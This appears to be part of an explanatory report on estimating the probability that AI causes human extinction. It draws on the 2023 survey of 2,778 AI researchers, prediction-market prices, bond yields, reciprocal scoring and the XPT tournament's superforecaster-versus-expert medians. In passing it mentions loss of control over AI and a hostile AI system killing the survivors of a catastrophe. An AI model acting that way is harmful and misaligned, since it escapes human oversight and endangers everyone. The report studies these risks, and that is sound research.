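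The first argument is stronger because it holds even if the experts' estimates are inaccurate, but it only justifies investigating the risk. Using an expert's 5% as a starting probability requires the second argument, which is weaker because experts study AI, while extinction would also depend on politics, biology and war. Experts also chose their field, which may bias their estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. It is hard to tell which way this would bias an estimate of extinction, since people who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to fear it but may also view it more favorably.

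### The survey of 2,778 AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey with published extinction estimates. In October 2023 the researchers emailed everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. They received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a rate of 15%. Their invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and they paid respondents $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes.

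Each respondent answered one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly everyone also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad, of AI that outperforms people at every task.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
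|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction, if such AI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The headline figure of 5% is a median. The arithmetic mean of the same answers to the first question is 16%, about three times as high.

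The second row is also a problem. Loss of control is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the means differ much less than the medians. Still, the pattern suggests that naming a mechanism made the disaster easier to imagine, and the outside view is supposed to prevent vivid scenarios from having that effect.

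The questions about automation produced a much larger inconsistency. Some respondents estimated when machines, without human help, would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. Both groups were told to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the dates should be close. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years.

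Grace and colleagues don't know why answers to the task and occupation questions differ so much. Only the task question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the occupation question came after several others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Thinking through a concrete job may make its difficulties more obvious. The gap also appeared in 2016 and 2022, and was more than sixty years each time.

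A subtler change in wording also affected the answers. Some respondents gave the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, while others gave the chance of this happening by fixed years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that if unimportant changes in a question can move the answers that much, even the pooled answer to one version is a poor guide to the truth.

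By comparison, the extinction medians look stable, at 5% or 10% under every wording. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but the median for each extinction question asked in both years stayed the same. That may reflect a settled opinion, or 5% may be the number people write when they think something is unlikely but don't want to dismiss it.

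The 2023 edition of the AI Impacts survey is the latest with published extinction figures. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" in October 2025. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported on a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them more optimistic for humanity. The two questions differ, and respondents didn't give a probability in either, so the change can't be converted into a new estimate of extinction risk.

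### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Because 85% of the researchers did not respond to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), its results may overrepresent those who care about AI risk. One commenter argued that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Scientific American made a blunter criticism in its headline, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

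Self-selection can greatly skew a group's estimate of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard answered a slightly modified version of the first extinction question beforehand. Their median was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the researchers. People who choose to spend an evening hearing about AI risk are not a representative sample, though the change in wording and the two years between the surveys probably explain some of the difference.

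AI Impacts tried to prevent this kind of bias and then looked for signs of it. The vague invitation gave people little reason to opt in or out because of their views on risk. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people quit over the extinction questions. The researchers looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond. Respondents educated there gave a higher median extinction risk, 10% rather than 5%, so their lower response rate would have reduced the overall figure.

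In the most convincing check, respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. They are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI risk. Only 10% of all respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs, too few to have produced the median by themselves.

So activists did not create the 5%, but a milder bias could still have raised it. On the question that nearly everyone answered, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 42% gave less. With a 15% response rate, the median for all the invited researchers would drop below 5% if just over 51% of the non-respondents would have given less than 5%. That is only nine percentage points more than among respondents, and comparing job types and citation counts can't rule out a difference that small. Bringing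 the median down to a fraction of a percent would take a much larger difference. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, but weaker evidence that the typical researcher's figure is 5% instead of, say, 2%.

The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey, from 2019, of researchers from two of the same conferences. Their median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 2%.

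### What respondents meant by 5%

Another objection is that people who aren't used to tiny probabilities write 5% when they mean something far smaller. This is worth taking seriously because question format has an enormous effect on the general public's answers. AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, but half the respondents gave 5% or more, including many who gave 10% or 50%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave somewhat higher figures than those who hadn't. If the objection were right, more practice with small probabilities should have led them to lower figures. This is a reasonable answer for AI researchers, most of whom work with probabilities, though nobody has tested them with the other format.

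It is harder to know what outcome the respondents had in mind. The questions combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts concedes that it cannot separate the two. Some respondents named other disasters when asked to explain their answers. The survey's 5% should therefore not be compared with the XPT experts' 3% as if both measured AI extinction.

The forecast also depends on which experts are asked. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. In Grace and colleagues' survey, people who had thought a lot about the issue gave a median of 9%, and those who had thought little about it gave 5%. A survey taken at one time can't show whether studying the arguments makes people more worried or worried people are more likely to study them.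 If the first is true, the well-read experts' figure is the better starting point, but if the second is true, it mostly reflects who chose to read.

### AI systems as forecasters

Since 2025, AI systems have become a third kind of forecaster worth considering. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* concluded that the best AI systems and the best human superforecasters were too close to tell apart, with AI perhaps slightly ahead in finance and humans slightly ahead elsewhere. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. The same bot was around 40th partway through the summer contest, which shows how much luck can affect rankings over so few questions. The post extrapolated from Metaculus's longer comparison of bots with professional forecasters, estimating 36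 points for the professionals, about 31 for the best bots, and parity around the start of 2027.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* was more sceptical of AI forecasters earlier in 2026. Superforecasters still led ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI forecasters. On questions taken from prediction markets, they scored 0.40 against 0.59 for the nearest AI system, where lower is better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result. But it fairly points out that the resolved questions were mostly short-term and rich in data, which is also true of much of the human record. AI systems have improved since both comparisons, so the best bots may now match or beat the professionals.

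For AI risk, the greatest advantage of these systems so far is probably their low cost. Astral Codex Ten describes a forecast that took five minutes and cost $8, whereas a team of human superforecasters might take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. The question was whether colds in the United States would become half as common by 2040. One system gave 7%, another 8.8%, and a human superforecaster 5 to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong, and nobody will know until 2040.

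*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the first of AI Impacts' extinction questions. Their overall estimate was twice the median of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed the estimate but widened their uncertainty, mostly toward higher risk. The answers should count as far fewer than 241 opinions because the models learned from much of the same text, which probably included news stories about the survey. If the errors of every pair of models had a correlation of 0.8, averaging all 241 answers would reduce the error no more than averaging 1.25 independent forecasts.

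## Prediction markets and paying for forecasts that may never be scored

Someone who answers 5% on a survey about extinction loses nothing if a better answer was 0.5%. In a prediction market, careless answers cost money, and traders can profit by spotting others' mistakes. This works well for events in the next year or two, but it fails almost completely for human extinction, because traders may wait a long time to be paid and nobody would be left to collect on a correct bet that extinction would happen.

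### How a price becomes a probability

Suppose an exchange sells a contract that pays $1 if the city library goes over budget and nothing if it doesn't. The contract costs 60 cents. A trader who thinks an overrun is 75% likely expects to get 75 cents back on average, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% can buy the "no" contract, which costs about 40 cents and pays $1 if the library doesn't go over budget. When neither side wants to trade any more at 60 cents, people read the price as a 60% chance of an overrun.

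Market prices imply a range of probabilities. In Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, traders bet on what the AI company Anthropic will be worth when it goes public. On 4 November 2026, "yes" on a value between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents and "no" cost 37.3 cents. Buying "yes" made sense only for someone who put the chance above 68.3%, and buying "no" only for someone who put it below 62.7%. For a value under $1.25 trillion, the same calculation gives a range of 0.6% to 2.4%. This imprecision hardly matters to someone betting on share prices, but a range that wide would cover much of the difference between the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

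The best argument for markets is that they reward people for correcting errors. A trader who knows that everyone else is wrong can keep buying until the price moves, and she earns more the further off it was, while a survey respondent with the same knowledge barely changes the median. Traders who know little lose money, which gives them a reason to bet small or stay out. Prices can also respond to news within minutes, whereas AI Impacts' latest published figures on extinction risk date from 2023.

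### Prices on AI questions

Kalshi and Polymarket, which The Information describes as the two biggest prediction markets, take real money. Metaculus is not a market, and Manifold is a market that uses play money. Manifold's *ML researchers’ median probability of existential risk from AI* explains that users create the probabilities by trading shares but can't cash out their winnings.

The real-money prices below come from *When will any company achieve AGI?* and *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, two pages on Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that lists Kalshi contracts. The Manifold price comes from Accrue, which lists that site's markets. On Metaculus, the user lbiii (2024) wrote the question about AI, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, and jzima (2017) wrote the one about extinction from any cause.

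| Event | Site | Date of figure | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI | Kalshi | 8 June 2026 | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 |
| OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | Kalshi | 3 April 2026 | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | Manifold | 12 June 2026 | 14% (814 traders) |
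| AI reduces the population below 5,000 before 2100 | Metaculus | 29 October 2025 | 2% (76 forecasters) |
| Humans go extinct by 2100 from any cause | Metaculus | 8 November 2025 | 1% |

Kalshi's contracts pay out based on what companies announce. A company that described its system as "near-AGI" would not trigger a payout, but one that claimed AGI early for publicity could. The 71% therefore can't be compared with Davidson's 8% chance of AGI by 2036, which depended on what the software can do.

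The extinction figures are hard to reconcile. Manifold's 14% is seven times Metaculus's 2%, although wiping out humanity can't be more likely than reducing it below 5,000. Metaculus users also gave AI alone a higher figure than all causes combined. Scenarios in which a few thousand people survive could explain that, but it seems more likely that different people answered the two questions. Manifold advertises forecasts that are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, which is impressive for elections but too imprecise to distinguish 0.38% from 3%.

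### Why nobody can profit from predicting extinction

A trader who buys "yes" on human extinction can't collect if she is right, because she will be dead. She can profit only by selling the contract earlier to someone more worried, who then has the same problem. A "yes" contract held to the end is worth nothing to a trader, whether the risk is 1% or 90%.

The "no" side does pay, but slowly. Take a contract on extinction by the end of 2050, 24 years away, when a safe bond pays 4% a year:

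value today of $1 in 24 years = 1/1.04²⁴ = $0.39

Anyone who pays more than 39 cents for "no" ends up with less than a bondholder, even if extinction is impossible. When "no" costs 39 cents, "yes" costs 61 cents, so the market could show a 61% chance of extinction and a trader certain that this was far too high would still have no financial reason to bet against it. For a contract that runs to 2100, "yes" could trade as high as 94 cents. At Manifold's 14%, "no" costs 86 cents and would return about 0.2% a year.

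A bond and a "no" contract both pay if someone is alive to collect and are worthless otherwise, so a self-interested trader buys the cheaper one, however likely they think extinction is. In the 2050 example, any "yes" price from zero to 61 cents could therefore persist. A pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, scrooge mcduck, makes both complaints about Manifold's extinction markets and concludes that they "trade more like opinion polls".

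Contracts on an AI catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would be somewhat better, because most of the winners would be alive and could collect if the exchange and the banks were still working.

### Partial remedies

An exchange could pay interest on the money that traders stake. If the interest matched the bond rate, waiting would cost nothing, and someone who thought "yes" was too expensive could afford to bet against it for decades. That would help a great deal with a question like whether AGI arrives by 2050. On a question about extinction, the price would still be meaningless. Traders could profit from betting "no" without risk and nobody would gain from holding "yes", so the price of "yes" would fall to zero however likely extinction was.

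A worried person could instead take the money first. Suppose a sceptic gives a worried friend $100 now, and the friend promises to repay $400 in 24 years if the world still exists. The sceptic expects to do better than with a 4% bond, which would turn $100 into $256. The friend also expects to come out ahead if she puts the chance of extinction above 36%, because a 64% chance of repaying $400 costs her the same on average as a certain repayment of $256. The terms two people accept are therefore some evidence of their beliefs.

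Loans like this reveal small risks poorly. For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3%, the break-even repayment is $264 instead of $256, which adds about 0.13 percentage points of interest a year. Any sensible lender would charge more than that to cover the risk that the friend goes bankrupt or refuses to pay.

One market, Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*, is meant to pay traders who are worried about extinction even if humanity survives. Its creator promises to poll experts in 2100 on what probability people in 2023 should have given to extinction, or something worse, before 2075. Seventeen traders had put the answer at 38%. They face a very long wait for payment, and one commenter asked what happens if the creator is dead by then.

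Contracts on earlier warning signs pay out sooner. scrooge mcduck suggests contracts on smaller disasters, because the worst plagues and wars are disproportionately worse than the middling ones, a pattern known as a power law. If AI accidents followed a similar curve, prices on the smaller ones would give some indication of how likely the largest is. This raises the reference-class problem again, because an AI takeover may not belong on the same curve as AI accidents.

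A warning sign is useful only if it would change people's estimates. Karger and colleagues propose measuring this with what they call the evidence ratio. Forecasters estimate the final risk twice, once assuming the sign appears and once assuming it doesn't. The ratio is roughly the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of opinion within each set of answers. If forecasters averaged 12% with the sign and 4% without it, with spreads of 3 points and 1 point, the ratio would be 8/2 = 4. For an unrelated sign, such as the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series, the ratio would be about zero.

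### Reading investors' beliefs from interest rates

If "no" on extinction is just a bond, then perhaps bond prices already contain the information. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after expected inflation, can help forecast when transformative AI will arrive. They consider two extreme cases, AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year and AI that causes human extinction. Their starting point is a standard economic formula called the Ramsey rule, which can be written as:

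*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how impatient people are, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth in consumption per person, and *γ* is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer, and no reason if they expect to be dead. Either way, people save less, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

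The real rate is 3% when *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1, growth is 2% and there is no extinction risk. It would be 31% if everyone confidently expected 30% growth. Using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts for 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates.

In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

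Low interest rates are good evidence that investors are not confident of a transformation, but much weaker evidence about whether they give it a 10% chance or a 1% chance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that in 30 years people are either dead or so rich that an extra dollar means almost nothing to them. A bond that matures then loses about 10% of its value today, which raises its yield by only 0.35 percentage points a year. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the XPT experts' 3% risk of extinction would add 0.04 points and the superforecasters' 0.38% would add 0.005, both too small to detect in a bond yield.

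Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also questions the link between growth and rates, arguing that different kinds of growth could affect saving differently. If AI mostly made existing goods plentiful, people might well save less. If it promised a treatment that added twenty healthy years of life, they might save more to afford it. People may also save more when the future looks uncertain. A disaster that left survivors could lower rates, because safe bonds would be especially valuable in a ruined economy. An AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity could therefore push rates down, while the risk of extinction pushed them up.

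Government bonds in 2026 still pay far less than 31% above inflation. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025, last revised July 2026) examined how US bond yields moved around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus users expected general AI sooner.

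Under the Ramsey rule, faster AI progress should raise yields, not lower them. In a simple model with *γ* at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. It would be odd if faster AI progress persuaded investors of either, and they discuss several other explanations. One is that AI profits may go to wealthy households that save a lot and want safe assets. Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that the falling yields need not be bad news for growth, and related work that Andrews and Farboodi cite suggests that AI makes government debt safer by improving public finances.

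According to Andrews and Farboodi, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Investors do seem to react to AI news, but nobody can convert that reaction into a probability of catastrophe until economists agree on why yields fall.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

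Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by paying people before anyone knows the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into two groups that don't communicate.
2. Forecasters research the question, discuss it within their own group and submit their forecasts.
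3. The organisers find the median forecast of each group.
4. They pay each forecaster according to how close she came to the other group's median, using the squared distance.

If the other group's median is 2%, a forecaster who said 3% missed by one percentage point and one who said 6% missed by four. The penalty is the square of the miss, so the second forecaster's penalty is 16 times as large. Forecasters can learn their scores within days, even on a question about 2100.

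The hope is that the best way to predict what careful strangers will say is to work out the right answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls accuracy the stable "Schelling point", the answer that people settle on when they can't communicate. But there may be other stable answers. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and all three expect careful research to lead to the same answer, only 500 million remains stable.

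Reciprocal scoring also helps with questions about policy. Suppose traders bet on how many deaths AI will cause if governments pause its development, and how many if they don't. The first figure might be higher because governments are more likely to pause when the danger is already high. With reciprocal scoring, organisers can ask what would happen if a policy began immediately and everything else stayed the same, even though nobody will ever observe that outcome.

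Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on questions that would soon have known answers. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including oil prices and the temperature in New York. They told one group that bonuses would depend on accuracy, another that bonuses would depend on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group that winners would be drawn at random. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for people competing on accuracy, −0.52 for those predicting the panel and −0.34 for the control group. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on a second measure that covered forecasters' whole range of uncertainty. The results show that reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring over a few weeks, on subjects with plenty of data.

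The Covid-19 test was closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters spent two weeks estimating how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the number of US deaths. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. The two teams' forecasts together implied that a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save more than 40,000 lives that year.

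The ranking partly agreed with later research. The forecasters expected little from a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, and a study of European regions also found restrictions on large gatherings among the least effective measures. But they ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked.

The teams' forecasts of total deaths, which could be checked against reported deaths, were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the United States reported almost 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the country had recorded nearly three times that many by the end of September. The teams' agreement on policies therefore did not guarantee that they understood the pandemic well, because reciprocal scoring would have paid them just as much for making the same mistake.

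### When everyone knows the last answer

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that this problem is worse for AI. Reciprocal scoring assumes that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to predict one another. But effort may uncover little evidence about extinction from AI, and forecasters can now look up the medians from the XPT, which also used reciprocal scoring, and make small adjustments. Later estimates might then converge even if forecasters have learned nothing new.

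The mathematical model in *Reciprocal Scoring* shows how strong the pull could be. Each forecaster cares about the truth with weight *α* and about matching the others with weight *π*, and her best answer is:

forecast = (*α* × her own estimate + *π* × what she expects others to say)/(*α* + *π*)

Normally, a forecaster's own estimate is also her best guess about what the others will report, so she reports it. But if she privately believes 8%, expects the others to repeat a published 3%, and gives matching them three times the weight she gives her own belief, her best answer is (8 + 3 × 3)/4 = 4.25%.

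To discourage cheating and cutting corners, Karger and colleagues recommend recruiting people who care about their reputations, keeping team membership anonymous and having judges reward well-argued explanations. They also want large teams, so that a forecaster who finds an obscure article can't safely assume that the other side missed it. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

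These precautions predate the XPT medians and don't stop anyone from looking them up. In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues concede that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They also write that "the unknowability of priors is critical", meaning that neither team should be able to guess the other's starting views. A published median makes those views much easier to guess. Their best answer is to pair each long-range question with short-range ones that can be scored against actual outcomes, which at least exposes groups that agree with each other but get the short-range questions wrong.

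The XPT results are mild evidence against the objection. The superforecasters' median was far below the 5% that kept appearing in their background material, so they evidently didn't just repeat the most familiar number. Later tournaments are a harder test because participants can now look up what superforecasters and experts predicted last time.

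## How far superforecasters and AI experts differ

Karger told Rodriguez that when he and Tetlock looked for estimates of AI risk before the XPT, they found a philosopher's personal figures, a quick survey from a conference and a few policy reports. Definitions of AI risk in these sources ranged from people finding AI annoying to human extinction. Karger's team spent about six months writing definitions for the tournament, and those for a single question could take up three pages. Superforecasters and experts then answered identical questions, so wording can't explain the differences between their forecasts.

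### Who took part

The XPT's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, reverses those two numbers. But a table in the same write-up counts AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so the tournament must have had more than 80.

The organisers looked for experts by contacting people at universities, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, climate change, biological threats or nuclear weapons, and by asking their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently judged each applicant's expertise from publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The medians for AI experts come from only about 30 people.

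Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, and it is unclear whether the selection raised or lowered their forecasts. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes the report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement treat preventing human extinction as a priority, so this probably raised the experts' forecasts. But Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they would rather spend 50 hours reducing the risks than forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't join because they thought the risks weren't real, which would have left a slightly more worried group of superforecasters. During the tournament, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

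### What each side could see

The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the subjects. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these teams, so superforecasters and experts could now read and answer each other's arguments.
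4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts and revised its own again.

All of this happened in writing on an online platform, and participants never met in person. They had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and together they wrote more than five million words. One participant remembered the team as about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. AI experts therefore had plenty of opportunity to read why superforecasters were unworried, and superforecasters to read why experts were worried, but only from the third stage on.

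All participants answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. The organisers set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on accuracy on the shorter-range questions. Team members also voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash.

For risks beyond 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, so participants also predicted what superforecasters and experts would answer. Hadshar counts this as an advantage over ordinary surveys, but the advantage is limited because, according to Karger, the published medians mainly reflect participants' own beliefs, which the organisers asked for separately and did not reward. A participant who put a risk at 8% and expected everyone else to say 3% could report both numbers honestly.

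### The gap on AI

The table gives each group's final median.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio falls to 37 for extinction by 2050 and 8 for extinction by 2100, while the difference grows from 0.02 percentage points to 1.1 and then 2.6. The 200-fold ratio probably deserves the least attention, because it depends on a superforecaster median of one in a million.

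Most of the disagreement concerns whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. The groups' median forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of 5.6. They appear to differ much less on how likely such a catastrophe is to end in extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts, though these percentages are rough because the two medians may come from different people.

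The gap also depends on whether forecasters assume that powerful AI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that AGI exists by 2070, meaning that cheap AI systems can fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. Among the 78 superforecasters who replied, the median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among the just over 20 AI experts who replied, it rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, under the same assumption, the medians were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. The experts' median for 2100 was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the AGI assumption and six times with it, while their median for 2200 was a little over twice as high.

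Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different dangers. When the organisers asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on these dangers, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar explains that superforecasters consider AI risk neglected, even though they think nuclear risk deserves more money overall. That seems right, and it means the two groups can disagree eightfold about the risk of extinction without disagreeing much about where to spend additional money.

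### Nuclear, biological and total risk

Experts may simply worry more about everything. The next table compares medians for 2100. The expert figure for a single cause comes from specialists in that subject where the tournament had them, and the expert figures for all causes combined come from all the experts.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
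| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% | About 1 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

Karger points to asteroids and similar dangers as evidence that experts don't exaggerate every small probability. Scientists have a good base rate for large asteroid impacts, drawn from millions of years of evidence, and superforecasters and experts gave almost the same estimate of that risk. Their agreement is encouraging for the outside view, but it doesn't show which group is right about dangers that have no such record.

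The Forecasting Research Institute says superforecasters and experts were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. But the ratios are almost the same, with experts giving a probability of extinction 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear war. So nuclear experts, like AI experts, were several times more worried about their subject than superforecasters were. The percentage-point gap is larger for AI mostly because both groups gave it higher probabilities.

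Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a median 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, nearly twice their figure for AI. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. A nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity and still leave billions of survivors, whereas a hostile AI system might go on to kill everyone else.

The biological figures are harder to compare with the others because nobody debated them. The tournament's funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens might spread dangerous ideas, so the organisers asked about pathogens only in the survey afterwards. Superforecasters put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.8% from engineered pathogens and 1% from natural ones, and the chance of extinction at 0.01% and 0.0018% respectively. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) treats the XPT as the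 best available source on future biological disasters and reports that the two groups disagree substantially on these risks too. According to Karger, many of Clancy's results about whether faster science is worth the danger depend on whose forecasts he uses.

Several hundred members of the public gave a median estimate of 2% for human extinction from AI by 2100, between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates. This does not make those forecasts more credible, because the same respondents' estimates fell sharply when the question's format changed.

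### The spread within each group

A group's median can hide wide disagreement among its members. In the first stage, superforecasters' estimates of AI extinction by 2030 ranged from zero to 21.9%. The highest estimate was far above the AI experts' final median of 0.02%. A few superforecasters answered zero, either because they were much too confident or because they rounded down a very small number.

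The medians can also shift when a few people leave the sample. The median forecast of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among all 88 superforecasters. Among the 78 who also answered the later survey, the median of the same tournament forecasts was 0.225%, about 40% lower. A similar change in the sample of AI experts lowered their median from 3% to 2%. Differences of that size between panels are therefore not good evidence that opinions changed.

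Experts disagreed with each other at least as much as they disagreed with superforecasters. Hadshar reports separate medians for the fifth of each group who best predicted other participants' answers:

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best-predicting fifth (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
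| Best-predicting fifth (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

These five experts gave AI extinction a lower chance than the typical superforecaster did. Five people are too few to represent a wider group, but their answers show that someone could know a lot about AI without giving a high estimate. The low figures are not necessarily more accurate just because these people understood everyone else's views so well. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters belong to a fairly small community that has discussed forecasts for years, so they may have known their friends' opinions without knowing anything more about AI.

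Participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so part of the spread in estimates probably comes from how fragile each person thinks civilisation is.

### How far the debate moved people

According to the announcement of the results, few minds changed, even among the most active participants. The AI extinction question was one of the exceptions. Between the first stage and the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%.

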